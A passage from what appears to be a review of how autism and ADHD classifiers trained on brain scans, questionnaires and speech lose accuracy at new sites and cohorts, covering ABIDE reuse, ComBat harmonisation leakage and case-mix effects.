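The projection gives weak support to that conclusion. Going from 1,150 to 10,000 people would raise the AUROC by 0.03, or about 3 percentage points of accuracy, whereas moving to a new cohort had lowered it by 0.08. A forecast from the curve also assumes the extra people resemble those already in the pool. A larger sample with more sites and a wider range of IQ might well make the models less sensitive to a change of cohort, but the curve cannot show whether it would.

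### A challenge at a single hospital

A classifier's score can collapse even when the site stays the same. In 2019 Schirmer, Venkataraman and colleagues ran a challenge in which all the scans came from one scanner model at the Kennedy Krieger Institute (*Neuropsychiatric Disease Classification Using Functional Connectomics*, 2020). The children were 8 to 12 years old, and the organisers matched patients and controls on age, sex, IQ and handedness.

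The released data came from 120 children with ADHD and 120 controls, 40 of whom formed a validation set. Entrants trained models to detect ADHD and submitted them in a sealed software package, which the organisers ran on 100 children whose scans had not been released. Of these, 50 were controls, 25 had ADHD, and 25 were autistic children who also met the criteria for ADHD. The challenge therefore tested whether a model could recognise ADHD in autistic children, not whether it could detect autism. The table gives the accuracy of the five entries. Chance is 50 percent.

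| Entry | Released validation data | Hidden children with ADHD and controls | Hidden autistic children with ADHD and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 53% | 55% | 53% |
| 3 | 73% | 53% | 45% |
| 4 | 83% | 55% | 43% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% | 53% |

Entry 1 shows how this can happen. Its developers tried combinations of atlases, connection measures and classifiers, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the 40 validation children. With so few children, the best of 100 models that guess at random would be expected to score about 70 percent.

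Only Entry 5 kept a useful score. It is a recurrent network, which processes a series one step at a time, and its input was the signals from 22 brain regions instead of a table of connections. It scored 68 percent on 50 children, but the 95 percent interval is 54 to 79 percent. On the autistic children it had the best AUROC of the five entries, 0.56, which is close to chance.

Schirmer and colleagues suggested that the autism results could reflect overfitting or a real difference between ADHD in autistic children and ADHD in other children. The evidence favours overfitting for four of the entries, because those models could barely detect ADHD in new children without autism. Their results therefore can't show whether ADHD differs in autistic children.

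### A Japanese classifier in five other cohorts

Itahashi, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable and transportable resting-state neural signatures characterized by functional networks*, trained a classifier without ABIDE data and then tested it on several cohorts, including ABIDE. The training data came from 730 Japanese adults, 180 of them autistic. Each person's scan gave measurements of 71,631 connections between 379 brain regions. They used LASSO logistic regression, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero, so each model depends on a limited number of connections. They trained 100 classifiers on different parts of the data, averaged their outputs to score each new person, and classified anyone scoring above 0.5 as autistic.

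The last column of the table below shows how similar the group differences in each new cohort were to those in the training cohort. For each connection, Itahashi and colleagues measured the difference between autistic people and controls, then correlated the new cohort's differences with the training cohort's across all 71,631 connections. A value of 1 would mean an identical pattern, and 0 would mean no relation.

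| Cohort | AUROC | Accuracy | Similarity of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese adults used for training (cross-validated) | 0.84 | 76% | – |
| New Japanese adults | 0.78 | 72% | 0.35 |
| ABIDE adults | 0.70 | 62% | 0.16 |
| Adolescents aged 12 to 17 | 0.71 | 66% | 0.20 |
| Children under 12 | 0.66 | 61% | 0.02 |
| Healthy Brain Network, mainly children and adolescents | 0.70 | 62% | 0.08 |

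All the scores for new cohorts were better than chance, and they generally fell as the cohort became less like the training one. They may be somewhat too high, because Itahashi and colleagues used the participants' diagnoses when adjusting the new cohorts for site differences, and this adjustment added 0.03 to 0.06 to the AUROC in the two adult cohorts. At the 0.5 cutoff, sensitivity and specificity were about equal in the training cohort, at 76 and 75 percent, but they were 63 and 78 percent among the new Japanese adults and 67 and 58 percent among ABIDE adults.

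The result for children is puzzling, because the classifier scored 0.66 even though their group differences had almost no relation overall to those of the Japanese adults. Itahashi and colleagues attribute this to LASSO having picked out the minority of connections that differ in autism at every age. They identified 141 connections that the models selected more often than expected by chance, and 41 of these differed in the same direction in all six cohorts. A connection with no real difference would do so about once in 32 times, because either direction would be equally likely in each cohort. The observed rate was 29 percent for the 141 connections and 10 percent for all connections. This is good evidence that the training picked up differences that recur in other cohorts.

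### What an AUROC of 0.70 means

The EU-AIMS score of 0.72 and the scores of about 0.70 from Itahashi and colleagues came from different models, countries and teams. Itahashi and colleagues also cite a few earlier tests on independent data, with performance between 67 and 75 percent. These similar results make it unlikely that the models detected only the quirks of one scanner or recruitment team, which would not recur elsewhere.

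However, some confounders do recur. Autistic people tend to move more in the scanner, and Nielsen and colleagues had to discard significantly more images from them than from controls. In most cohorts, the healthy volunteers also have a higher average IQ than the autistic participants. Ubaida and colleagues' model reached an AUROC of 0.615 using differences of this kind, without any brain data. Itahashi and colleagues found no significant correlation between average head movement and AUROC, but the two groups could still have differed in movement.

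With an AUROC of 0.70, the classifier also can't diagnose autism reliably. At the cutoff Itahashi and colleagues used, it missed 33 of every 100 autistic adults in ABIDE and wrongly flagged 42 of every 100 controls as autistic.

Itahashi and colleagues also applied the classifier to people with other diagnoses. It flagged 58 percent of 62 people with ADHD, 56 percent of people with schizophrenia and 33 percent of people with depression, compared with 63 percent of the autistic people and 22 percent of the healthy controls among the new Japanese adults. If those rates held in a clinic where half the patients were autistic and half had ADHD, the classifier would be right about 53 percent of the time.

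Itahashi and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that autism, ADHD and schizophrenia share some brain characteristics. That may be true, and the lower rate for depression is evidence that the classifier does not respond to just any psychiatric diagnosis. But the results could also reflect differences in movement, medication or sleep quality between healthy volunteers and some groups of patients. The cause matters little for diagnosis, because the classifier cannot separate autism from ADHD either way.

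The difference in quality between the models is enough to explain why a model of ADHD failed on autistic children in the 2019 challenge, while Itahashi and colleagues' model of autism flagged people with ADHD. Their classifier was trained on 730 people and worked in new cohorts, whereas most entries in the challenge did not work even for ADHD.

### A 95 percent score from 60 people

Studies continue to report far higher accuracies on ABIDE. In *Beyond Anatomy*, Madani, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained graph networks, which treat brain regions as points and the connections between them as links. On a selected set of 400 people, half of them autistic, a combination of five such networks correctly classified 95 percent of the test group.

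The result is 57 correct classifications out of 60 people, from one split of the data. All 60 came from sites that were also in the training data. Madani and colleagues say they may have used test-group scores to decide which version of the networks to keep. Another of their results, 84.0 percent for a single network, can't have come from 60 people, because 50 correct classifications give 83.3 percent and 51 give 85.0. They report this discrepancy and could not resolve it.

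Madani and colleagues also ran a separate analysis of 1,035 people with five-fold cross-validation. A graph network classified 58 percent of them correctly and a support vector machine 69 percent. Calling everyone non-autistic would have been right for 51 percent. The two analyses used different networks, atlases and image processing, so the results should not be described as a fall from 95 to 58 percent. Both figures come from the same family of methods on the same public dataset, though, and the one from the larger sample is close to what others have found since 2013. Madani and colleagues cautiously conclude that the 95 percent is not evidence of performance at new sites.

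### Whole sites left out

Three recent papers tested models on ABIDE sites that were absent from training. Their lowest result, 65 percent, is an AUROC and their highest, 82 percent, is an accuracy, so the two are not directly comparable. The table shows both measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

The widest gap is between Fuentes and Patterson, who used functional scans, and *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (Rahman, Shojaee-Mend and Hatamikia, 2026), which combined scan types. The third result comes from *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (Chen, 2025), which used only brain anatomy.

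| | People | Scans | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes and Patterson | 860 | Functional | 0.65 | 61% (balanced) |
| Chen | 1,112 | Anatomical | 0.80 | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 871 | Functional and anatomical | Not reported for this test | 82% |

Fuentes and Patterson divided 20 sites into five groups and left out one group at a time. For each group left out, they used only the training sites to choose the 300 connections most strongly related to diagnosis, then fitted a form of logistic regression. They mainly aimed to improve the predicted probabilities rather than the ranking. Mixing in a small contribution from simpler models made the probabilities more accurate at 18 of the 20 sites, but the AUROC stayed at 0.65.

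Rahman and colleagues held out each of 17 sites in turn for testing. Accuracy averaged 82.0 percent and ranged from 63.6 percent at Kennedy Krieger (21 of 33 people) to 95.5 percent at Trinity (42 of 44). In their comparison on the same sites, three earlier methods averaged 63.8, 64.7 and 74.2 percent. Because the methods were tested on nearly the same people, the choice of sites cannot explain the 18-point gap between the highest and lowest averages.

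One likely contributor is how their model uses other people in the sample. It links people based on age, sex and site, and mixes each person's features with those of the people they are linked to. In ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, adding these links raised accuracy from 77.4 to 82.6 percent for functional scans and from 73.3 to 81.0 percent for anatomical ones. Some of that gain could come from site and sex, which are associated with diagnosis in ABIDE. When a whole new site is tested at once, its members may also be linked mainly to one another, which could help the model adjust to an unfamiliar scanner, but a clinic that tests one patient at a time would not have that help.

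Rahman and colleagues also chose their way of combining the two kinds of scan on the same 871 people. Their method scored 84.4 percent in ten-fold cross-validation, against 83.0 and 81.3 for two alternatives. Leaving out a site afterwards does not correct for choosing the method this way, because people from that site had already influenced the design. But gains of one to three points are too small to explain most of the difference from other methods, so the 82 percent result needs to be repeated independently before anyone can say what produced it.

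Chen's result is also hard to reconcile with others. Its AUROC of 0.80 from anatomy alone is far above the 0.66 from anatomy in the 2018 competition, where dozens of teams competed. Chen's network relied most on areas along the outer edge of the brain, and Chen acknowledges that this could reflect the software that strips the skull from the image. The network's AUROC on its own validation data also levelled off at about 0.74, so a higher score on new sites is surprising, although Chen used a second classifier for the final step.

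The lower results agree better with the rest of the evidence. Ubaida and colleagues' support vector machine scored 0.68 at ABIDE sites left out of training, and Itahashi and colleagues' classifier, trained without ABIDE data, scored 0.70 on ABIDE adults.

### One dataset, many teams

Itahashi and colleagues cite an estimate that 93 percent of classification studies of autism used the same public dataset, ABIDE. This reuse can inflate scores across the field even if every team cross-validates carefully. Researchers build on the atlases, connection measures and networks that did best on ABIDE in earlier papers, and publish if they do better. Even when a model is tested on people left out of its training, those people's diagnoses have already influenced its design through the earlier results.

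Rahman and colleagues list eight earlier models for the same 871 people, with accuracies from 71.0 to 81.1 percent, and report 84.4 percent for their own. On 871 people, an accuracy near 75 percent has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the best of 100 equally good models would be expected to exceed their true accuracy by about 3.7 points. Choosing the model with the highest score could therefore explain the difference between neighbours on the list, but not a rise from 70 to 84 percent. The rest must come from real improvement, from information other than the scans, or from more direct leakage. Dong and colleagues found no significant differences among five kinds of model, which is evidence against large real improvements from network design alone.

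Researchers also choose which participants to include. Each team may have had good reasons for excluding certain scans, but exclusions can raise a classifier's accuracy. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* covers 22 deep-learning studies of autism, with accuracies from 50 to 94 percent. The 18 that used ABIDE drew on subsets of 110 to 1,054 people. One of the highest accuracies, 92.8 percent from anatomical scans, came from the smallest study, which had 42 people and no cross-validated result.

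Re-using data distorts the scores of methods more than their ranking. Traut and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order on EU-AIMS as on their hidden data, and they cite a similar pattern in machine-learning competitions on other topics. ABIDE therefore remains useful for comparing methods, provided the differences between them are larger than chance would produce.

To estimate a classifier's accuracy reliably, researchers need to test it on people whose data did not influence its development. EU-AIMS met this requirement in 2018, and so did the Japanese cohorts, but a cohort stops meeting it once researchers start developing models on it. Schirmer and colleagues kept their challenge open to new entries after 2019, using test scans they had never released. Even hidden scans become a less reliable test if a team can submit repeatedly and see each score, because it can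 then tune its model to the hidden children, much as the 2018 entrants tuned theirs to the public data.

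## Detecting and removing differences between recording sites

Brain-scan classifiers usually perform worse at sites that supplied none of their training data. Part of the loss comes from site effects, the differences between recording sites. Researchers can measure these and try to remove them by harmonisation, a statistical adjustment of the pooled data. Careless harmonisation leaks the test participants' diagnoses into the data. Itahashi and colleagues' tests of a Japanese classifier in new cohorts are among the best evidence that a classifier can transfer, but they used a form of harmonisation with this fault.

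### What differs between sites

Scanners differ in make and field strength, and sites choose their own scan length, interval between images and instructions to the person being scanned. All of these can change the measured connections, even in the same person.

Participants also differ between sites. *VAE deep learning model with domain adaptation, transfer learning and harmonization* (Deshpande, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists the participants used from each ABIDE site. In the first release, the average age was 10 at Kennedy Krieger, 15 at New York University, 27 at Caltech and 33 at a Dutch site, the Social Brain Lab. Four of the 18 collections had no female participants. Head movement varies with both the participants and the procedure, since young children find it harder to lie still and some sites make it easier for them than others do.

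All these differences can act as confounders in ABIDE, because its sites also vary in their proportion of autistic people.

### Four tests for site effects

One test is to train a model to predict the site from the scans. If it does better than chance, an autism classifier trained on the same scans could also use site information, though the test doesn't show that it does. Researchers should run the test separately on autistic people and controls, because otherwise real signs of autism could help the model identify sites with more autistic people. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* avoids this problem by using only healthy people, 1,740 in total from 36 sites. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease, recordings of people's walking predicted the site both among patients and among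 controls. Differences in the participants' measured characteristics explained only part of this.

A second test measures how well a model performs without the scans, using only site, age, sex and similar information. The classifier then has to beat that score rather than 0.5, the AUROC expected by chance. *M2LG-DG* (Hasan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for depression on four sites left out of training. Age, sex and years of education gave an AUROC of 0.567, only about 0.05 below the 0.619 from brain scans alone. The nearest equivalent for autism is Ubaida and colleagues' model without brain data, which reached 0.615 on ABIDE.

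Shuffling the diagnoses within each site gives a similar baseline. It keeps each site's proportion of patients, so a model trained on the shuffled labels can still score well by recognising the site. Shuffling across the whole dataset breaks every link between the data and the diagnosis, so the score should fall to chance. In the Parkinson's study, 98 of the 133 people came from sites with only patients or only controls, so shuffling within sites could not change their labels. Shuffling the other 35, who came from the one site with both groups, left most of the apparent accuracy in place. The AUROC at that site was 0.668, with an interval that included chance.

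A third test is to compare results from random splits with leave-one-site-out results. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) did this with ABIDE data, although its model predicted head movement from IQ rather than predicting diagnosis. R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and negative when a model does worse than predicting the average, was positive with random splits but negative at all 19 sites when each was left out of training. The model had learned which sites had high IQ and little movement, and this did not help at a new site.

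A fall of this kind can also happen because sites differ in their average level of movement. Even if people with higher IQs moved less at every site, a model could predict IQs that are too high or too low overall at a new site and get a negative R². Similarly, an autism classifier's cutoff can fail at a new site even when the classifier ranks people as well as before. Researchers can distinguish a failed cutoff from a loss of ability to rank people by reporting both accuracy and AUROC for each site.

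The fourth test is to report results for each site separately. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.80 at eight sites and 0.50 at two would average 0.74, which hides that it performs no better than chance at those two. In Hasan and colleagues' depression data, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 at one hospital to 0.64 at another. The cutoff transferred even less well between hospitals. At the first, the classifier detected 46 percent of patients and correctly classified 85 percent of controls, while at the other it detected 75 percent of patients and correctly classified 38 percent of controls.

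A classifier can fail at a small site by chance. If its true AUROC is 0.70 at all of 20 sites, each with ten autistic people and ten controls, it would still be expected to score 0.50 or lower at about one of them.

### How ComBat adjusts the data

ComBat is the most common harmonisation method. Johnson and colleagues developed it for genetic data, and Fortin and colleagues adapted it for brain scans. It treats a person's value *y* on one connection as

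y = α + βx + γ + δε

Here α is the average over all sites, *x* is a characteristic such as age, and β is the effect of that characteristic. The site adds a shift γ and multiplies the remaining variation ε by a scale δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and then reverses the site's part:

adjusted value = α + βx + (y − α − βx − γ) / δ

A site with few people gives unreliable estimates of γ and δ, so ComBat pulls both towards values typical of that site's other connections. Statisticians call this borrowing of information empirical Bayes estimation. For the shift,

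γ = w × (shift measured on this connection) + (1 − w) × (site's average shift over all connections)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

where *n* is the number of people at the site, *s* is their standard deviation on this connection, and τ measures how much the site's true shift varies between connections.

Suppose sites A and B each scan 20 people of similar ages, with the same proportion of autistic people. Across both sites, one connection has an average of 0.40 and a typical standard deviation of 0.20, and τ is 0.05.

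| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Average on this connection | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Measured shift | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average shift over all connections | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Weight *w* on the measured shift | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Shift after shrinking | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| Scale before and after shrinking | 0.8, 0.9 | 1.2, 1.1 |

(The shrunken scales are assumed, to keep the example short.) Now take a person at site A with a value of 0.57 and a person at site B with 0.55. Their adjusted values are

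0.40 + (0.57 − 0.40 − 0.08) / 0.9 = 0.50

0.40 + (0.55 − 0.40 + 0.07) / 1.1 = 0.60

The two people looked almost identical before the adjustment, but now the second has a clearly stronger connection. ComBat shrinks the gap between the site averages from 0.20 to about 0.05. Some of the gap remains because ComBat treats part of the difference as chance variation. If site B had scanned 200 people, the weight would be 0.90 and the shift −0.09, so ComBat would remove more of the gap.

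The method works less well when sites have few participants or when participants differ greatly between sites. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025), on a different kind of brain scan, cites a recommended minimum of 20 people per site. Its results got worse when the training data covered an age range of only 10 or 20 years, and when age affected the measurements differently in the populations being combined. Some ABIDE sites have fewer than 20 usable scans, and the children at Kennedy Krieger and the adults at the Social Brain Lab do not overlap in age, so any estimate of the age effect between them depends on other sites.

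Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks*, worked out what a shared age correction leaves behind. The error in the measured difference between autistic people and controls at a site is

(site's own age effect − shared age effect) × (age gap between the groups)

A shared age correction might assume that a connection weakens by 0.01 a year when it actually weakens by 0.02 at one site. If the autistic people there are three years older than the controls, a false difference of 0.03 remains after correction, and a classifier could wrongly use it as a sign of autism.

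### How harmonisation leaks

Fitting ComBat to the whole dataset before splitting it lets the test participants influence the estimated site shifts and scales. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* found that this inflates performance, most clearly when each site's sample is small. The remedy is to estimate the shifts and scales from the training participants only and then apply them to the test participants, as in *Early detection of Alzheimer’s disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning*. This works only if every test participant's site is also in the training data.

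A more serious leak occurs when researchers include diagnosis among the characteristics *x*. They do this to keep ComBat from removing some of the real difference between autistic and non-autistic people. Suppose 80 percent of the people at site B are autistic, compared with 20 percent at site A, and autistic people score 0.10 lower on this connection. Autism then accounts for 0.06 of the 0.20 gap between the sites. Without the diagnoses, ComBat would treat the whole gap as a site effect. With them, it removes only the other 0.14 (before shrinking) and leaves site B 0.06 lower.

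Using diagnoses to preserve autism-related differences while removing site differences is right for a study of group differences but wrong for testing a classifier, because the test people's diagnoses then affect their site's adjusted average. A model can learn that people from a site with a low average are probably autistic. This can happen across thousands of connections, including many where the estimated effect of autism is only chance. *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) notes that researchers still commonly use this approach, although in real use nobody knows the diagnosis beforehand. The leak is worst when the proportion of patients varies most between sites. If all the patients are at one site and all the controls at another, no formula can separate the effects of site and diagnosis. The Seoul retinal photographs, taken in two different rooms,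 had this problem.

Madani and colleagues report that ComBat used the diagnoses in their analysis of 1,035 people from ABIDE, and that they could not confirm that it was fitted only to the training set. Their accuracies of 58 to 69 percent may therefore be too high.

*Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification* describes another option, which is to estimate site effects from controls only and use those estimates to correct everyone's data. This prevents real differences in autistic people from being mistaken for site effects. But to estimate a test site's effects this way, researchers have to know which of its participants are controls.

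### The Japanese classifier without harmonisation

Itahashi and colleagues used ComBat to harmonise their training data and their new cohorts separately, giving it the participants' diagnoses, ages and sexes both times. They also reported results without harmonisation for the two adult cohorts.

| Cohort | AUROC, harmonised | AUROC, not harmonised | Accuracy, harmonised | Accuracy, not harmonised |
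|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE adults | 0.70 | 0.64 | 62% | 60% |
| New Japanese adults | 0.78 | 0.75 | 72% | 66% |

Itahashi and colleagues take the difference as evidence that harmonisation is needed. Some of it is probably a real benefit, because removing scanner differences should help a classifier. The rest may be leakage, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. When Ubaida and colleagues harmonised left-out ABIDE sites without using diagnoses, the AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.03 for two of their models. A similar gain here would give an AUROC of about 0.67 for the ABIDE adults.

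The leak does less damage here than it would in cross-validation, because the classifier's weights were learned from other people's data. When ComBat is given the diagnoses, it sets each new site's average according to the site's share of autistic people, along whatever direction separates the two groups in the new cohort. If the weights were unrelated to that direction, this would raise autistic people's scores about as often as it lowered them. The leak can therefore exaggerate an ability the classifier already has, but is unlikely to create one. The results without harmonisation, 0.64 and 0.75, support this because both are above chance.

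The conclusion that the classifier transfers therefore still holds, but by a smaller margin. The scores for children, adolescents and the Healthy Brain Network, between 0.66 and 0.71, came from data harmonised in the same way. If they fell by as much as the adult scores did, the classifier would score only 0.60 to 0.63 in children. Itahashi and colleagues also found that including unusual sites in the training data did not affect performance in the new cohorts. Three of these sites had an unbalanced ratio of autistic people to controls and one used a different scanning protocol.

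### Harmonising one new patient

A clinic that has just installed the classifier has only one patient to harmonise, rather than a group of diagnosed people. ComBat cannot determine from one scan whether a weak connection is due to the scanner or the patient. In the example above, if site B had one person instead of 20, the weight on the measured shift would be 0.04. Nearly all of the correction would then come from the site's average shift over all connections, which would also depend on that one patient. According to *Distributed Harmonization*, several extensions of ComBat also cannot handle sites that join after harmonisation.

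The simplest solution is for the clinic to first scan at least 20 healthy volunteers, estimate its own shift and scale from them, and apply these fixed values to every patient. The volunteers would need to be close in age to the patients, and the clinic would probably have to repeat this after any scanner upgrade.

Other methods need fewer people. *ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites* describes an extension of ComBat that came close to the standard version's results with fewer than five people from the new site, or with a different mix of diagnoses. It also describes NeuroHarmony, an earlier method that predicts the correction from the image quality of a single scan. Researchers have validated NeuroHarmony only in healthy people, so it is unclear how it would correct the poor images that result when an autistic child moves a lot.

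Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies*, found that existing ways of combining harmonisation with machine learning either cause data leakage, leave some of the site effect in place, or weaken real associations. Their method, MIRTH, harmonises the test participants' data using plausible diagnoses filled in by a statistical model instead of the true ones. They tested it on brain volumes from two studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. The evidence for ComBat-Predict also includes Alzheimer's data. Neither method has yet been tested on brain connections in autism, where the differences between groups are much smaller.

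### Models trained for unseen sites

Researchers can also train a model to rely on patterns that hold across sites, instead of correcting the new site's data. This is called domain generalisation. Wang and colleagues' method, CORE, estimates the effects of age, sex and head movement separately at each training site. It keeps only the connections that differ between patients and controls in the same direction at most sites. For a new patient, it applies an average of the training sites' corrections, giving more weight to sites that are more consistent with the others. It needs no diagnosis and no other scans from the new site, so a clinic could use it for a single patient. But it cannot remove the shift in measurements caused by the new scanner.

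Hasan and colleagues' method, M2LG-DG, also uses information about the person. During training, it makes the internal representations of people who share a diagnosis but come from different sites more similar. It does not do this for people from the same site, whose representations may be similar only because they shared a scanner.

| Method | Data from sites left out of training | AUROC | Best rival's AUROC |
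|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Autism, ABIDE | 0.657 | 0.638 |
| Wang and colleagues | Depression, Chinese sites | 0.662 | 0.632 |
| Wang and colleagues | ADHD, American children | 0.753 | 0.728 |
| Hasan and colleagues | Autism, New York University | 0.692 | 0.689 |
| Hasan and colleagues | Autism, University of Utah | 0.741 | 0.720 |
| Hasan and colleagues | Depression, four Chinese sites | 0.695 | 0.673 |

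The gains are at most 0.03. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ABIDE, AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.064 across sites, more than three times the gain. General-purpose techniques for making models robust to new settings did not help there. Two of them, CORAL and IRM, scored 0.557 and 0.588, while a plain graph network scored 0.621.

Wang and colleagues compared CORE with 18 other methods, but not with a support vector machine or logistic regression. Those simpler models did about as well as CORE on left-out ABIDE sites in tests by Fuentes and Patterson (0.65) and by Ubaida and colleagues (0.68), although the samples were somewhat different. There is therefore little evidence so far that training specifically for unseen sites works better than a careful linear model.

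Another problem with Hasan and colleagues' autism results is that their model's inputs included three IQ scores, so it could have benefited from the difference in average IQ between ABIDE's controls and its autistic participants. Most of the rival methods used only scans. They tested a model without scans on the depression data, and the same test on ABIDE would show how much of the 0.69 and 0.74 came from IQ.

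Deshpande and colleagues instead tried domain adaptation, which uses scans from the new setting without their diagnoses. They trained a network on ABIDE's first release while also training it to represent scans from the two releases in similar ways. They then tested how well it sorted 126 people from the second release into autism, Asperger's syndrome and control groups. Accuracy was 65.1 percent without adaptation, 69.0 percent with it and 70.6 percent with ComBat in place of adaptation. Adding 1,827 people from two other datasets as extra controls raised the adapted network's accuracy to 73.8 percent.

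The total improvement, from 65.1 to 73.8 percent, amounts to 11 more people classified correctly out of 126. The ComBat figure may be too high, because the team harmonised the data before splitting it into training and test sets. All the models had low F1 scores, between 0.27 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 falls when a model misses people in a group or wrongly assigns others to it, so these scores suggest that much of the accuracy came from the largest group. Many institutions contributed to both releases, so this was not a test on unseen sites.

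### The same failure in ADHD scans

Site effects are not specific to autism. *Rhamba* (Pandey, Doodipala and colleagues, 2026) used data from 973 people, 362 of whom had ADHD, in ADHD-200, a public collection similar to ABIDE. Versions of two established networks had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.69 when training and test people came from the same mix of sites. Their AUROCs fell to between 0.45 and 0.51, no better than chance, when the test people came from sites left out of training.

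Pandey and colleagues' own model correctly classified 93 percent of the people it had trained on, 57 percent of a validation set and 47.5 percent of people at unseen sites. The drop from 93 to 57 percent is mainly overfitting. Only the further drop to 47.5 percent plausibly reflects the effect of moving to a new site. The data were also unusually rough, because the researchers deliberately kept scans that lined up poorly with the standard brain template.

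Other results on ADHD are much higher. Wang and colleagues' 0.753 came from a different collection with whole sites left out. On ADHD-200 itself, *Information Bottleneck-Guided Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Interpretable Neurodevelopmental Disorder Diagnosis* (2025) reports accuracies between 74 and 82 percent at left-out sites, even for simplified versions of its network. These are hard to compare with Pandey and colleagues' AUROCs, because accuracy depends on each site's proportion of patients. Labeling everyone in Pandey and colleagues' sample a control would be 63 percent accurate, and more accurate at a site with few patients. Calculating both models' AUROCs on the same people at each left-out site would show whether the networks differ that much.

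## Classifiers of behaviour, speech and questionnaires in new populations

Classifiers that use parents' answers to questionnaires should avoid many of the site effects that disturb brain scans, because they need no scanner. Several teams have tested these classifiers, and others that use voices or home videos, on new populations. Some classifiers lost little accuracy, while others did no better than guessing. Equipment explains only part of the difference in results, because the mix of people often changed as well.

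### A community sample and a clinic in Taiwan

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical correlates of errors in machine-learning diagnostic model of autism spectrum disorder*, trained classifiers on the Social Responsiveness Scale (SRS), a questionnaire about autistic traits, in two Taiwanese cohorts. The clinical cohort had 1,203 autistic and 1,182 non-autistic people, and the community cohort had 35 autistic and 3,297 non-autistic people.

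| Trained on | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical cohort | Clinical cohort | 91–95% | 93–94% |
| Community cohort | Community cohort | 91–100% | 89–96% |
| Community cohort | Clinical cohort | 65% | 95% |

The community-trained model detected 65 percent of autistic people in the clinical cohort, while models trained on that cohort detected 91 to 95 percent. The country and the questionnaire were the same in both cohorts, so these do not explain the gap. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, even though the community cohort had few autistic people. If the 91 percent detected in the community cohort means 32 of 35 people, the Wilson interval runs from 78 to 97 percent, well above 65.

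About 1 percent of the community cohort was autistic, compared with half of the clinical cohort. This difference in numbers cannot by itself change the sensitivity of a finished model, because sensitivity counts only the autistic people. (It does lower the positive predictive value. At 96 percent specificity, at most about one flagged person in five in the community cohort would be autistic.)

Sensitivity depends on which autistic people are in the cohort. Epidemiologists call the range of severity, age, ability and other conditions within each group the case mix. Wang and colleagues examined the people the models misclassified. In both cohorts, the non-autistic people a model flagged had more behavioural symptoms than other non-autistic people and were more likely to have ADHD. The autistic people a model missed tended to have fewer behavioural symptoms. Those the community model missed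 also had higher IQs, more aggressive behaviour, and fewer social and attention problems.

These errors would be expected if the models partly measured general behavioural difficulty. In a community sample, such difficulty indicates autism fairly well, because most non-autistic people there have few difficulties. It is less useful for identifying autistic people who have few difficulties besides autism.

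A classifier's sensitivity can vary widely with the mix of symptoms among the autistic people in a cohort. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model flags 95 percent of autistic people who have many behavioural symptoms and 50 percent of those who have few. Its sensitivity is about 90 percent in a cohort where nine in ten autistic people have many symptoms, but 65 percent where only a third do. The difference arises with the same model and cutoff, and without data leakage.

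A different cutoff would have recovered only part of the loss. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity and specificity together give Cohen's *d*:

*d* = Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity)

For the community-trained model in the clinical cohort, this gives 0.39 + 1.64, or about 2.0, compared with 2.8 to 3.2 for the clinic-trained models. Even with the best balanced cutoff, the community-trained model would classify about 84 percent of each group correctly, a smaller share than the clinic-trained models. Its weights for the answers were therefore also wrong, perhaps because 35 autistic people were too few to train it on.

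### When the comparison group changes

A classifier meant to separate autism from ADHD lost accuracy mainly because of who made up the ADHD group. In *Use of machine learning for behavioral distinction of autism and ADHD*, Duda, Ma and colleagues (2016) used SRS score sheets from 2,775 autistic people and 150 people with ADHD. Five of the 65 questions were enough for an AUROC of 0.965 in cross-validation. But the data came from collections built for autism research, and most of the people with ADHD were siblings of autistic people.

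The same group then asked parents recruited online 15 of the questions. Of these parents, 248 had an autistic child and 174 had a child with ADHD. Models trained on the older data had an AUROC of 0.82 on the new answers. The autistic children's answers had similar distributions in both samples. The ADHD answers differed between the samples on all 15 questions, and the siblings' answers in the older data had been milder and more uniform.

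The new data also came from 15 questions asked online instead of a full questionnaire, and parents reported the diagnoses. These changes applied to both groups, but only the ADHD answers shifted noticeably. When the researchers mixed the two samples and cross-validated again, the AUROC was 0.89. That figure applies to people like those in the mixed sample, so the classifier still needs testing on another outside sample.

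### Speech in a new task and a new language

The microphone and the room affect a voice recording, as well as the speaker. In a 2013 competition to identify autistic children from their speech, successful algorithms relied more on differences in background noise and echo than on the voices, a problem similar to the one with the Seoul photographs.

Even without that problem, speech classifiers have transferred badly. One published method, a support vector machine using acoustic measurements, had a reported accuracy of 88 percent. A research team retrained it on recordings of 132 Danish and American boys, 74 of them autistic. The Danish boys retold stories and described short videos, while the American boys only retold stories. The team removed background noise, kept each boy's recordings together when splitting the data, and trained a separate model for each combination of language and task.

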